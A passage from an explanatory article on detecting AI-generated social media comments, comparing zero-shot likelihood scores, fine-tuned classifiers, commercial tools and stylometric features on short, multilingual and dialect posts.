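Binoculars would classify comment A as human-written and comment D as machine-written, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. Fast-DetectGPT gives comment D a score of 0.6, much closer to the typical human value of 0 than to the machine value of 3.

### Slang, stock phrases and split words

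Comparing a comment's surprise with its expected surprise corrects for slang only if the scoring model has learned the slang. Suppose a newer model gave "slaps" and "fr" a probability of 0.20 each and the rest of the table stayed the same. The total surprise would fall to 23.0 and the Binoculars score to 0.94, close to the threshold. With an outdated model, a machine-written comment in current slang looks human-written. Dialect spellings probably have a similar effect, since African American English tweets have high perplexity.

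Text unlike the scoring model's training data generally gets a human-like score. Hans and colleagues scored random strings of tokens, which averaged about 1.35, while human writing averages about 1. They also tested Binoculars on ChatGPT's Arabic, Bulgarian, Russian and Urdu, and it missed much of this text. They suspect this is because Falcon is weak in these languages. Comments in a little-known language or dialect are therefore unlikely to be flagged, whether a person or a model wrote them.

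Stock phrases cause the opposite error. Of 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues scored, three fell below the 0.901 threshold, including the US Constitution at 0.76 and Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech at 0.81. People wrote these texts, but they appear so often in training data that models can reproduce them. Some familiar texts still pass because their expected log-perplexity is low too. The lyrics of "Blowin' in the Wind" had a log-perplexity of only 1.12, but the expected value was 1.22, so the song scored 0.92. A low score means that a similar model could easily have produced the text, which is also true of comments like "Great point!" that people write.

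Unfamiliar spellings add noise because a model's vocabulary is a fixed list of words and word pieces. The model may treat a common word as one token but split a respelled or rare word into several. Suppose the Hindi word "karu" in comment C has a probability of 0.02. As one token, it has a surprise of 3.9 and a perplexity of 50. If the model splits it into "kar" with a probability of 0.1 and "u" with 0.2, the word's probability and total surprise stay the same, but the surprise is averaged over two tokens, so the perplexity is only 7.

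Splitting a word can also raise the average surprisal. A model that has rarely seen Hindi in Latin letters may assign both pieces a low probability. Such effects partly average out in a long article, but two or three split words can determine the score of an eleven-word comment.

### Results on social media posts

In MultiSocial, Macko and colleagues tested five zero-shot methods on all 22 languages together.

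| Method | AUC, all languages | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.75 | 0.69 (Catalan) | 0.94 (Hungarian) |
| LLM-Deviation | 0.75 | 0.68 (Catalan) | 0.94 (Hungarian) |
| S5 | 0.74 | 0.68 (Catalan) | 0.94 (Hungarian) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.74 | 0.61 (Catalan) | 0.81 (Czech) |
| Binoculars | 0.72 | 0.62 (Catalan) | 0.80 (English) |

LLM-Deviation has an overall AUC of 0.75, which is lower than its AUC in 20 of the 22 languages and its average of 0.83 across them. It often separates human and machine texts within a language, but its scores seem to have a different range in each, so a human comment in one language can score like a machine comment in another. A platform that used LLM-Deviation would need a separate threshold for each language. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUC across the languages is 0.73, almost the same as its overall AUC. Subtracting the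 expected surprise probably makes its scores more comparable across languages, although Fast-DetectGPT separates the texts less well than LLM-Deviation within most of them.

LLM-Deviation's scores were computed with GPT-J, a 2021 model trained mostly on English text, yet the method's AUC was higher in Hungarian (0.94) than in English (0.80). How well the model knows a language therefore does not explain the ranking of languages. The AUC also varied by platform, averaging 0.88 on Discord and 0.69 on Gab across the zero-shot methods.

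Machine posts that imitate particular users are harder to detect than MultiSocial's paraphrases. On Trokhymovych and colleagues' dataset of such imitations, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.665 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.681. Fast-DetectGPT did worse when the imitating model was larger, with an AUC of 0.737 for the small Gemma 3n and 0.629 for Qwen3 235B. Showing the imitating model five of the person's older discussions lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUC from 0.693 to 0.669.

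On Fox8-23, the tweets from bots that had revealed themselves as bots, the AUC fell to 0.550 for Binoculars and 0.543 for Fast-DetectGPT. Part of this drop may come from the dataset's uncertain labels. Even so, a moderator using either score on single tweets would do only slightly better than guessing.

The same study tested GECScore, a zero-shot method that doesn't use token probabilities. It asks a language model to correct a text's grammar and classifies the text as machine-written if it needs few corrections. Its AUC was 0.646 on the imitations and 0.593 on Fox8-23. Comment B would probably pass as human, because a corrector that expects standard English would rewrite most of it. A machine imitation of the dialect would pass for the same reason.

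Results were worst on the short disaster posts that Zhou and Zhan collected. They ran both methods with model pairs from five families (Falcon, Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma), and the AUC ranged from 0.417 to 0.517. Nine of the ten combinations scored below 0.5, so they tended slightly to score machine posts as more human than the human ones. Many of the human posts read like headlines, such as "82 killed as 7.2-magnitude earthquake hits Philippines", and headlines are easy for models to predict. The machine posts also came from a model fine-tuned on posts of this kind.

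### Choosing the scoring model

The most accurate scoring model is usually the one that wrote the text. When Bao and colleagues had Llama 2 13B write news stories, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.93 with Llama 2 as the scoring model and 0.70 with a fixed pair of older models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo. A moderator doesn't know which model wrote a comment, so has to use a stand-in. Bao and colleagues leave open which stand-in is best and say that no single model covers all languages and subjects.

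How well a stand-in works depends on the model that generated the text. With the Falcon pair, Binoculars missed 3% of 129 texts by Gemini 1.0 Pro and 58% of 129 texts by a GPT-4 version from March 2024.

Researchers have since tried newer scoring models. *SPADE* (2026) runs both detectors with pairs from the Falcon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing part of the probability distribution so that Fast-DetectGPT can use commercial models whose full probabilities are not available. *VietBinoculars* (2025) adapts Binoculars to Vietnamese, again with two closely related models.

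There is only weak evidence that a multilingual pair of models improves Binoculars on comments in many languages. Trokhymovych and colleagues replaced Falcon with Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version because Falcon doesn't support all the languages they covered. In their test on MultiSocial texts, Binoculars then had an AUC of 0.709 ± 0.015, while Macko and colleagues had measured 0.725 with Falcon. The two tests may have used different samples, but they show no clear gain from the multilingual pair.

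The Qwen pair also did better in Russian than in the languages it should know best. On the imitated posts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was 0.749 in Russian, 0.623 in English and 0.565 in Chinese, although Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. A fine-tuned Qwen model wrote Zhou and Zhan's machine posts, but the Qwen pair was still the worst of the five at detecting them with both methods.

### Why a threshold set on essays fails on comments

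Hans and colleagues chose the 0.901 threshold because it gave the highest accuracy on news, fiction, student essays and medical abstracts, using up to 512 tokens of each text. Comments are shorter and less formal than these texts, and both differences affect the scores.

*DetectRL-X* (2026) measured the effect of register on average log-likelihood, where values closer to zero mean more predictable text. Human academic writing averaged −2.44, human web text −2.08 and machine text about −1.90. A threshold of −2.17, halfway between the academic and machine averages, would misclassify the average human web text as machine-written. Slang and dialect would make many comments less predictable, moving their scores toward the human side.

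Fast-DetectGPT's score, d, grows with the square root of the number of tokens if the average gap and the spread per token stay the same. If a 200-token machine text scores 3, a 12-token comment by the same model would score only 0.7. A threshold of 2, reasonable for the long text, would therefore miss most of the model's comments. The Binoculars ratio doesn't grow with length in this way, but it is less stable for short texts because one unlikely word has more influence on the average. In *DetectRL-X*, the standard deviation of human log-likelihood was 0.83 for texts of 64 tokens and 0.42 for texts of 512.

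A new threshold can correct a shift in scores, but it can't separate human and machine scores that overlap. Zhou and Zhan first applied a stricter published Binoculars threshold of about 0.854 to their disaster posts. It flagged 1.8% of the machine posts and 1.4% of the human ones. They then set new thresholds using 6,000 posts about other disasters, aiming for 5% false positives. Across the two methods and five model families, these caught between 1.5% and 3.3% of the machine posts. Thresholds chosen to balance the two kinds of error sometimes flagged most posts, whether human or machine. With the Qwen pair, Binoculars flagged 87.5% of the machine posts and 92.1% of the human ones.

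### Newer methods and short texts

*Short-PHD* (Wei, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a zero-shot method for short texts that uses geometry instead of word probabilities. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which the method treats as a point in space. It picks random groups of these points, joins each group with the shortest network of lines, and measures how quickly the network's length grows as the groups get larger. It uses this growth rate to estimate the text's dimension, which tends to be lower for machine text.

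The estimate is unstable when there are few points. One remedy is to put an unrelated passage in front of the text, measure the dimension of the combination, and average the results over several such passages. On human-written stories, this cut the standard deviation of the score from 1.49 to 0.79, while the gap between human and machine averages shrank only from 1.33 to 1.03. On 50-token texts, where the machine versions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the AUC rose from 0.653 to 0.830.

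This is an improvement, but the 50 tokens were cut from longer texts such as how-to articles and answers to questions. Comment D would supply about nine points, and the unrelated passage would make up nearly all of the combined text.

Another approach is to score only the least likely tokens. Every writer uses predictable words such as "with" and "the", so they are weak evidence of who wrote a text. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that ignoring them raised the average AUC of plain likelihood by 25 percentage points and that of Fast-DetectGPT by 4, bringing both above 0.90. It illustrates the effect on Reddit texts with GPT-2 as the generator, a much older model than those people now use to write comments.

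This approach would leave very little to score in a comment. Keeping the least likely quarter of each comment's eight scored tokens in the earlier table would leave "album" and "slaps" from comment A, and "totally" and the emoji from comment D. The result for comment A would then depend even more on how well the scoring model predicts the slang.

NTS, a 2026 method that *SPADE* includes in its comparison, scores a text at two temperatures. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. At a low temperature, the model's most probable tokens become more likely and the rest less likely, so the score of a text made mostly of probable tokens should change differently from that of a text with many unusual words. NTS needs only one scoring model, so there is no need to find a matched pair for each language. But it still depends on which tokens that model rates as probable,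 and in comment D nearly every word could be probable whether a person or a machine wrote it.

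## Training a classifier on labelled comments

A zero-shot score always counts predictable wording as evidence of a machine, even on posts such as Zhou and Zhan's, where this rule did slightly worse than guessing. A trained classifier instead learns from labelled comments what to count as evidence, so it can pick up any difference between the human and machine-written ones, including accidental differences caused by how the comments were collected.

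### From a pretrained model to a detector

Developers usually start with a pretrained model such as XLM-RoBERTa, which learned to fill in hidden words in web text from about 100 languages. The model can turn each token of a comment into a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning and context. Developers then fine-tune it on labelled comments to make it a detector.

1. The software splits a comment into tokens and puts a special marker at the start.
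2. The model computes a list of numbers for every token. The list for the marker, h, serves as a summary of the whole comment.
3. A small added layer multiplies h by a list of weights, w, adds a constant, b, and converts the result into a value between 0 and 1: p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). This is the estimated probability that a language model wrote the comment.
4. The software computes a penalty, which is −log p if the label is "machine" and −log(1 − p) if it is "human".
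5. It changes w, b and the pretrained model's own weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats the process with other comments.

Suppose a comment ("nah this album slaps fr, no skips 😭") is labelled "human", but the classifier initially gives it a probability p = 0.8 of being machine-written. The penalty is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. If training on this and similar comments lowers p to 0.3, the penalty falls to about 0.36.

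Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use the same formula to compute a single score for every comment. A classifier can combine many weak cues and weigh them by context, so a missing apostrophe might matter in an English tweet but not in a Hindi one. It also learns from the labels whether a cue points towards a person or a machine. The advantage is large when the test data resemble the training data. Trokhymovych and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on their imitations of real users, and it had an AUC of 0.969 on messages by users it had not been trained on, compared with 0.681 for Fast-DetectGPT on the same messages.

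### Results on familiar data

Macko and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained models on the training part of MultiSocial, leaving out the texts generated by Gemini. On the test part, the three largest models, with seven billion parameters or more, had AUCs of 0.973 to 0.977. The four smaller ones, including XLM-RoBERTa, had AUCs of 0.954 to 0.959. No zero-shot method exceeded 0.75.

A gap of 0.02 in AUC is noticeable at a strict threshold. The F1 scores that Macko and colleagues report for a target of 5% false positives imply that the classifier built on Llama 3 8B detected about 93% of the machine texts, the one built on XLM-RoBERTa about 86%, and Fast-DetectGPT about 29%. These estimates assume that 5% of the human test texts were in fact flagged.

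Even one-sentence replies contain usable signs of their origin. Pagan and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, a predecessor of XLM-RoBERTa, on the replies of each of their nine models and an equal number of human ones. With ordinary prompting, its accuracy was at least 85% on every platform. On the most human-like replies the researchers could produce, it was 70 to 80%. Replies on X were harder to classify than those on Bluesky and Reddit.

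In both studies, the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, and almost all came from the same models. A moderator doesn't know which model wrote a comment or what the prompt was, so these figures show what is possible under favourable conditions.

### Results on unseen data

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, built a classifier called OSM-Det to measure how much machine-written text appears on the blogging site Medium, the question-and-answer site Quora, and Reddit. They trained it on AIGTBench, a collection of human-written texts and output from 12 language models. It was 97.9% accurate on the collection's test set.

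Trokhymovych and colleagues compared OSM-Det with other detectors on four datasets. The table shows the AUC, with a dash where they report no result.

| Detector | Training data | MultiSocial | AIGTBench | Imitations of real users | Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det | AIGTBench | 0.675 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.620 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | MultiSocial | 0.974 | 0.935 | 0.700 | 0.582 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Imitations | – | – | 0.969 | 0.714 |
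| mBERT | Imitations | – | – | 0.961 | 0.720 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Imitations | – | – | 0.964 | 0.722 |
| Binoculars | None | 0.709 | 0.740 | 0.665 | 0.550 |

The classifier trained on MultiSocial scored 0.974 on MultiSocial itself but only 0.582 on Fox8-23, a dataset of tweets from bots that inadvertently revealed they were bots. The lower score is barely better than that of Binoculars, which needs no training. OSM-Det's score fell just as sharply, but its developers trained it only on English, which put it at a disadvantage on the two multilingual datasets.

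The uncertain labels in Fox8-23 lower every classifier's score, but they can't explain the differences between classifiers, because all of them were tested against the same labels. The classifiers trained on imitations of real users scored about 0.14 higher than the one trained on MultiSocial.

Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that rephrased human posts, like those in MultiSocial, are poor training material for finding real bots. This is plausible, but the two training sets also differ in their platforms, subjects and generating models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rephrasing. A result of 0.72 is also too low for judging single posts. Averaging the same classifiers' scores over many posts from one account gives much better results.

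Developers can also overestimate how well a classifier will handle new data if their test changes only one thing. Sun and colleagues used nine models absent from AIGTBench to polish 5,000 human texts, and OSM-Det's accuracy on the results was between 92.5% and 99.9%. The models were new, but the researchers had also used polishing to make some of the training data. OSM-Det's false-positive rate on human posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit was 1.4% to 1.8%.

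Zhou and Zhan then ran OSM-Det on their disaster posts, which differed from Sun and colleagues' data in writers, subject, length and generating model. Sun and colleagues had chosen platforms known for longer and more detailed posts. On the disaster posts, OSM-Det's AUC was 0.521. At its standard threshold, it flagged 39.0% of the machine posts and 37.8% of the human ones, so its false-positive rate was more than 20 times as high as in its developers' own test.

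Zhou and Zhan's own classifier, whose AUC of 0.817 was partly due to accidental traces, was OSM-Det with only its final layer retrained. With a threshold set on another group of disasters, it caught 28.1% of the machine posts and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the human ones. This was much better than before retraining, but it still missed most of the machine posts.

### Platform, generating model and language

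Macko and colleagues measured how much the choice of training platform matters, using English and Spanish texts and keeping the total amount of training data the same. The table shows the mean AUC of their seven classifiers on each platform.

| Trained on | Discord | Gab | Telegram | Twitter | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord only | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Telegram only | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
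| All five | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Macko and colleagues found that Discord posts were easy to classify whatever the training data, but classifiers trained only on Discord did badly on other platforms. Training on Telegram alone worked as well as training on a mixture of all five platforms, which they tentatively attribute to the varied length and form of Telegram messages. Trokhymovych and colleagues found only a small difference between platforms for their best classifier, with an AUC of 0.980 on Reddit and 0.954 on Telegram. They suggest that Reddit's longer messages account for the difference.

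Larger generating models are harder to detect, especially for a classifier that has no examples of their output. The classifier trained on imitations had an AUC of 0.978 on imitations by the small Gemma 3n and 0.961 on imitations by Qwen3 235B, and its training data included output from both. The classifier trained on MultiSocial, which contains no text from either model, had an AUC of 0.812 on Gemma 3n and 0.596 on Qwen3 235B.

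Dawkins and colleagues tested this more directly with four unmodified models. They trained one classifier on each model's tweets and tested it on tweets from all four, using the same prompt and topics. The table shows the accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50.

| Tweets written by | Trained on Llama 3.2 1B | Trained on Llama 3 8B | Trained on GPT-4o mini | Trained on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
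| Llama 3.2 1B | 98.1 | 95.9 | 71.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.1 | 99.6 | 80.3 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.6 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 97.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

Classifiers transfer unevenly between language models. One trained on Llama 3.2 1B correctly classified 95.3% of tweets in the GPT-4o test, but one trained on GPT-4o mini correctly classified only 71.3% in the Llama 3.2 1B test. Training on text from only one company's models is therefore risky, even when the prompt and subject stay the same.

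Classifiers can also work in languages that are missing from their training data. Macko and colleagues trained their seven models on Telegram messages, first in English alone and then in an equal mixture of English, Spanish and Russian with the same total number of texts. The English-only classifiers had a mean AUC of 0.81 in Arabic and 0.73 in Chinese, and the mixture raised these to 0.89 and 0.86. In English, the mixture lowered the mean AUC by only 0.01. For three of the models, including XLM-RoBERTa, the mixture made no significant difference in any language.

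All three models that Trokhymovych and colleagues fine-tuned did worst in Chinese, even though the training data included it. Their XLM-RoBERTa classifier had an AUC of 0.733 in Chinese and between 0.932 (Persian) and 0.984 (French) in 16 other languages. The classifier trained on MultiSocial scored 0.440 in Chinese, worse than guessing. Trokhymovych and colleagues don't explain these results. XLM-RoBERTa reached 0.93 on MultiSocial's own Chinese texts, so the model can handle the language. The cause more likely lies in the Chinese messages or imitations in Trokhymovych and colleagues' dataset.

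These results don't show how a classifier would treat comment B, in African American English, or comment C, in Hindi mixed with English, because neither dataset has labels for dialect or code-mixing. If most of the human examples in standard English are casual and most of the machine ones are polished, a classifier might learn to treat dialect as a sign of a human author and so miss bots that write in dialect.

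### Ready-made tools and human judges

Moderators are more likely to use an existing tool than to train their own. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes GPTZero and Pangram, two widely used commercial detectors, as trained neural networks. Pangram's developers pair human texts with similar machine-written ones, which makes it harder for the network to rely on subject or length. They also use negative mining, which generally means finding human texts that the current version wrongly flags and adding them to the next round of training.

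Dawkins and colleagues ran GPTZero and three free tools, all unadjusted, on tweets written by GPT-4o. ChatGPT Detector and OpenAI's detector are trained classifiers, and OpenAI's dates from the time of GPT-2. People wrote half of the tweets in each test. The table shows the accuracy (%).

| How GPT-4o produced the tweet | GPTZero | Binoculars | ChatGPT Detector | OpenAI's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
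| From a short description of a topic and stance | 94.5 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 38.0 |
| By paraphrasing a human tweet once | 68.7 | 49.8 | 54.8 | 50.5 |
| By paraphrasing it three times in a row | 77.5 | 50.6 | 57.4 | 50.7 |
| By writing ten variations on a human tweet | 62.3 | 52.6 | 56.0 | 50.9 |

GPTZero was good at recognizing tweets that GPT-4o had composed, but much weaker on human tweets that GPT-4o had reworked. Accuracy also doesn't show how many errors were of each kind. An accuracy of 94.5% could mean that GPTZero wrongly flagged 11% of the human tweets and missed no machine ones, or that it missed 11% of the machine tweets and flagged no human ones.

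Dawkins and colleagues recruited crowd workers, who did better than the free tools on GPT-4o's tweets but were only 61.2% accurate. Moderators who know their community may do better, but they are still likely to make many mistakes if they rely on their impression of one short post. When someone has adapted the generator to the platform's style, accuracy falls close to chance for both these tools and people.

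Asking a chatbot whether a machine wrote a post is no substitute for a trained classifier. Zhou and Zhan asked four small open models, and their AUCs on the disaster posts ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, where 0.5 is chance. The Llama model labelled 13.3% of the machine-written posts and 19.2% of the human-written posts as AI. Today's largest chatbots may do better, but Zhou and Zhan did not test them.

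### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who wanted to use commercial detectors in their own studies have run most of the recent tests. The detectors do well on long texts, but few of the tests cover text as short as a comment.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, reports the most favourable result. It tested GPTZero and Pangram on 200 human and 200 machine texts, divided among research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, news articles and Reddit posts, and both tools classified all 400 correctly. However, only 50 of the human texts were Reddit posts, and a tool with a 6% false-positive rate on such posts would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 50. The human texts also came from the public benchmark RAID, which detector companies can use for training.

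*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks seven detectors by an overall quality score. Pangram came first with 0.982, followed by GPTZero with 0.909. Originality.ai, a third commercial tool, scored 0.897. It caught more machine text but also flagged more human text. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers controlled for length, but they did not test short posts separately.

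Good tools can disagree even on full news articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The tools disagreed on 118 articles, and for 108 of these, Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which tool was wrong.

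Pangram's strongest result is its low rate of false alarms on web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a test of Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages of up to 750 words from a control period, when there should have been almost no machine text. Pangram flagged two pages, while an openly available detector flagged 1,593. Pangram also caught 70.8% of machine texts in languages other than English, compared with 36.3% for the open detector.

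Chen et al. (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, show how little of this applies to comments. They used Pangram 3 on campaign websites, emails and posts on X. They excluded samples under 70 tokens, as Pangram requires, and note that it works best on complete sentences and more than 100 words. Chen et al. still treat the estimates for X with caution, although the remaining X samples averaged 125 tokens. All four sample comments would fall far below the 70-token minimum.

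A moderator can't assume that one detector's false-positive rate resembles another's. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) cites a test of 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents in which the false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Classifiers in use, and why developers keep retraining them

*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Meta uses on its own platforms to detect AI-generated images and video, rather than comment text. The classifier processes every post with more than 500 views, or millions of posts a day. Meta adds up the results for each creator instead of acting on single posts. It exempts creators with high engagement, and shows posts from the remaining heavy users of AI less often to new and occasional users.

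In Meta's own evaluation, 88.6% of the posts the classifier flagged were AI-generated, and it caught 85.3% of all AI-generated posts. But a post was labelled AI-generated if its text or comments contained terms such as "Midjourney" or "AI art", or if an earlier version of the model had suggested such a term. The developers then grouped similar posts and had people confirm the main groups. An AI-generated image that nobody had remarked on could therefore count as genuine, which would make the classifier look better at finding AI content than it is. Because the labels depended on words, the developers hid 90% of the text during training so that the model also had to learn from the images. Without this step, it missed more AI content.

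Meta collects new examples and retrains this classifier continuously. Developers of text classifiers have the same need, for several reasons.

A classifier can become outdated as new generating models appear. OpenAI's GPT-2-era detector, which had not been updated, scored 38.0% on topic-based tweets written by GPT-4o. OpenAI later released another detection tool but withdrew it because it was unreliable. Trokhymovych and colleagues recommend regularly adding output from the newest models, produced with varied prompts, to the training data because larger models are harder to detect.

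Human writing changes too. A classifier trained on human comments from 2018 has no examples of newer slang, so its scores on comments that use it are unpredictable. Formats and habits on a platform also change, and the poor transfer from Discord to Twitter suggests that such changes can make a classifier less accurate.

Each retraining in effect produces a new detector, so a published accuracy applies only to the version tested. The evaluations above used three versions of Pangram within about a year. A threshold that allowed 1% false positives before an update may allow more or fewer afterwards, so a moderator has to measure the rate again on recent human comments.

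Recent human comments are the hardest training data to obtain, because nobody can be sure that a person wrote a comment posted after 2022. If developers update only the machine-written examples, the classifier can learn to tell old comments from new ones. It would then be most likely to flag comments from people who use the latest slang.

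## Measuring writing style

Stylometry relies on features that people can count and check, such as commas, emoji or uses of the word "the". By contrast, a trained classifier gives a moderator a score but no reason, because it bases the score on a list of numbers that no person can interpret.

Researchers developed methods for measuring writing style to settle questions of authorship. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) describes the classic case, in which Mosteller and Wallace counted 70 function words in twelve of the *Federalist Papers* that either James Madison or Alexander Hamilton had written. Function words are grammatical words such as "by", "the" and "that". Every writer needs them on every subject, and most people choose them without thinking.

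### Where the features come from

Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, reviews the evidence for each kind of feature. Function words work well under controlled conditions. When eight Dutch students each wrote nine texts, 60 function words identified the right author out of two 81.5% of the time. Accuracy was 88.1% with 50 function words and eight punctuation marks.

Character sequences are short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation, usually three characters long, such as "ing". They capture spelling habits, word endings and common words at once, without a word list. In a comparison of 39 kinds of measure on articles by forty British columnists, short character sequences were the best at identifying the author. In the same study, adding punctuation to word frequencies raised accuracy from 45% to 61%.

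Forensic linguists look for personal quirks, such as habitual misspellings. These are distinctive but rare, so a short text can easily contain none. Emoji are a newer feature of this kind. On Reddit, a test of whether two samples had the same author was 79% accurate using 20 emoji features and 87% accurate using 27 conventional features. When the samples came from different communities, accuracy hardly changed with the emoji features but fell 27 percentage points with the conventional ones. The test included only people who use emoji.

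Sentence length, word length and vocabulary richness are among the oldest and weakest measures of writing style. Mendenhall, who studied word length in the 1880s, thought it useful only for ruling out possible authors. Statisticians later devised indices of vocabulary richness that were meant to be independent of text length, but all of them vary with it.

The older features were not designed for comments. In an experiment that Wang cites, reliable authorship attribution needed about 2,500 words of Latin prose, or 5,000 words of a novel in English, German, Polish or Hungarian. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of the attributions were wrong.

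A sampling calculation shows why. *Stylometry for Noisy Medieval Data* (2020) describes a study of saints' lives that kept a feature only if the shortest text was long enough to measure it within a chosen margin of error. For a word that makes up a share p of someone's writing, the usual formula for the number of words needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²,

where e is the margin of error at 95% confidence. To measure a 5% share to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 words. A comment has about ten.

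### Counting features in comments A and B

The table shows six features of comment A ("nah this album slaps fr, no skips 😭") and comment B ("he been told yall that, ion know why folks still arguing"), before and after one small change. The emoji does not count as a word.

| Feature | A | B | Change | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas per 100 words | 14.3 | 9.1 | Delete the comma | 0 | 0 |
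| Words per sentence | 7 | 11 | Replace the comma with a full stop | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Emoji per 100 words | 14.3 | 0 | Add one emoji | 28.6 | 9.1 |
| Share of function words | 29% | 36% | Count "yall" and "ion" as function words | 29% | 55% |
| Letters per word | 3.7 | 4.1 | Spell out "fr" and "ion" | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Type-token ratio | 1 | 1 | Repeat one word | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Deleting a comma from a 1,000-word article lowers its comma rate by 0.1 per 100 words. In comment A, the same edit lowers the rate by 14.3. Average word length is steadier because every letter in the comment contributes to it, which may be one reason it stayed useful in Pagan and colleagues' tests on one-sentence replies.

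Character sequences supply only a little more data. Comment A contains 33 three-character sequences and comment B contains 54, and nearly all occur only once. The two comments share only one sequence, a space followed by "th". Two comments by the same person could easily have just as little overlap.

### Comparing a comment with machine writing in general

A moderator can use these features to check whether a comment resembles machine writing in general, or whether it resembles the account's earlier writing. These checks can give different results because a bot that has posted generated comments from the start shows no change in style, while an honest user who starts translating with ChatGPT shows a large one.

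*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether measuring style can detect machine-written text. It trained simple classifiers on 284 countable features of texts from 30 models in ten kinds of English writing, including news, stories and reviews. When the training and test texts came from the same kind of writing and the same model, the average AUC was 0.989 and the average F1 score was 0.787. When the training data included neither the kind of writing nor the model family being tested, the AUC was still 0.951, but the F1 score fell to 0.602. The classifiers still usually scored machine texts above human ones, but the threshold for labelling a text as machine-written no longer suited the scores.

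Most style features helped with some models or kinds of writing but not others. Only vocabulary richness was useful throughout, and it is hard to measure in short comments because they rarely repeat a word.

In *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines* (2023), Kumarage, Garland and colleagues found that punctuation and phrase length were the most useful style features for detecting machine-written tweets. Vocabulary richness and readability scores added little, probably because they need longer texts. On single tweets, a classifier that used only style features was 77.1% accurate, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model 80.7%, and a combination of the two 87.5%. The machine-written tweets came from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are far weaker than today's models, so these figures are out of date. The gain from combining the methods suggests that style features can capture something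 that a neural classifier misses.

### Bots and people on Weibo

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Linguistic Differences between AI and Human Comments in Weibo*, studied real exchanges on Weibo, which publishes a list of accounts run by language models. They searched for 2024 posts that contained these accounts' names and collected 463,382 comments on those posts, 46,021 by the bots and 417,361 by other accounts. Some bots commented because the post mentioned them, and others commented unprompted. The human label is less certain than the bot label, since an ordinary account could also have posted text from a chatbot.

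They measured 34 features in five groups, several of them specific to Chinese:

- **Structure:** the number of characters, words and sentences, and the average length of words and sentences.
- **Word choice:** very common words, negations, intensifiers, words such as "think" and "believe", and words that set the tone at the end of a sentence.
- **Readability:** spelling and grammar errors, rare characters and connecting words.
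- **Symbols:** spaces, punctuation, numbers, emoji, links, pictures and mentions of users.
- **Sentiment:** an overall score and counts of words for seven emotions, including affection, anger and surprise.

The bots wrote longer comments with fewer errors, used many more words of affection, and favoured words such as "absolutely" and "definitely". They mostly used a moderate amount of punctuation, whereas people tended to use none, a normal amount or far too much. Emotion words were the classifier's most important features and symbols were among its least important, unlike in Kumarage and colleagues' English tweets. Li and Zhang suspect that punctuation conventions differ between the two languages.

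Their classifier, which learns how much weight to give each feature, had an F1 score of 91.8% on held-out comments. Here F1 covers the machine comments only:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

The precision was 91.1% and the detection rate 92.5%. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model did slightly better, with an F1 score of 93.4%, but took 21 times as long to train.

About half of the comments in the test set were machine-written, so a precision of 91.1% means the classifier wrongly flagged 9 to 10% of the human ones. But in the full collection, where only one comment in ten came from a bot, about half of the comments it flagged would be human.

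The classifier missed 5.3% of the comments bots made after a post mentioned them and 11.9% of those they made unprompted. The prompted comments often followed a formula. For example, when asked which friend suited a user best, the bots repeatedly answered that the two were a perfect match and should start chatting. The classifier did worst on assistants that reply in a particular blogger's style, the type of bot most similar to one posing as an ordinary user.

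Li and Zhang split the comments at random, so the same accounts could appear in both the training and test data. Two official Weibo reply bots wrote 3,329 of the roughly 7,300 machine comments in the test set. The classifier may therefore have learned the style of a few known bots, and the study does not show how well it would detect unfamiliar ones.

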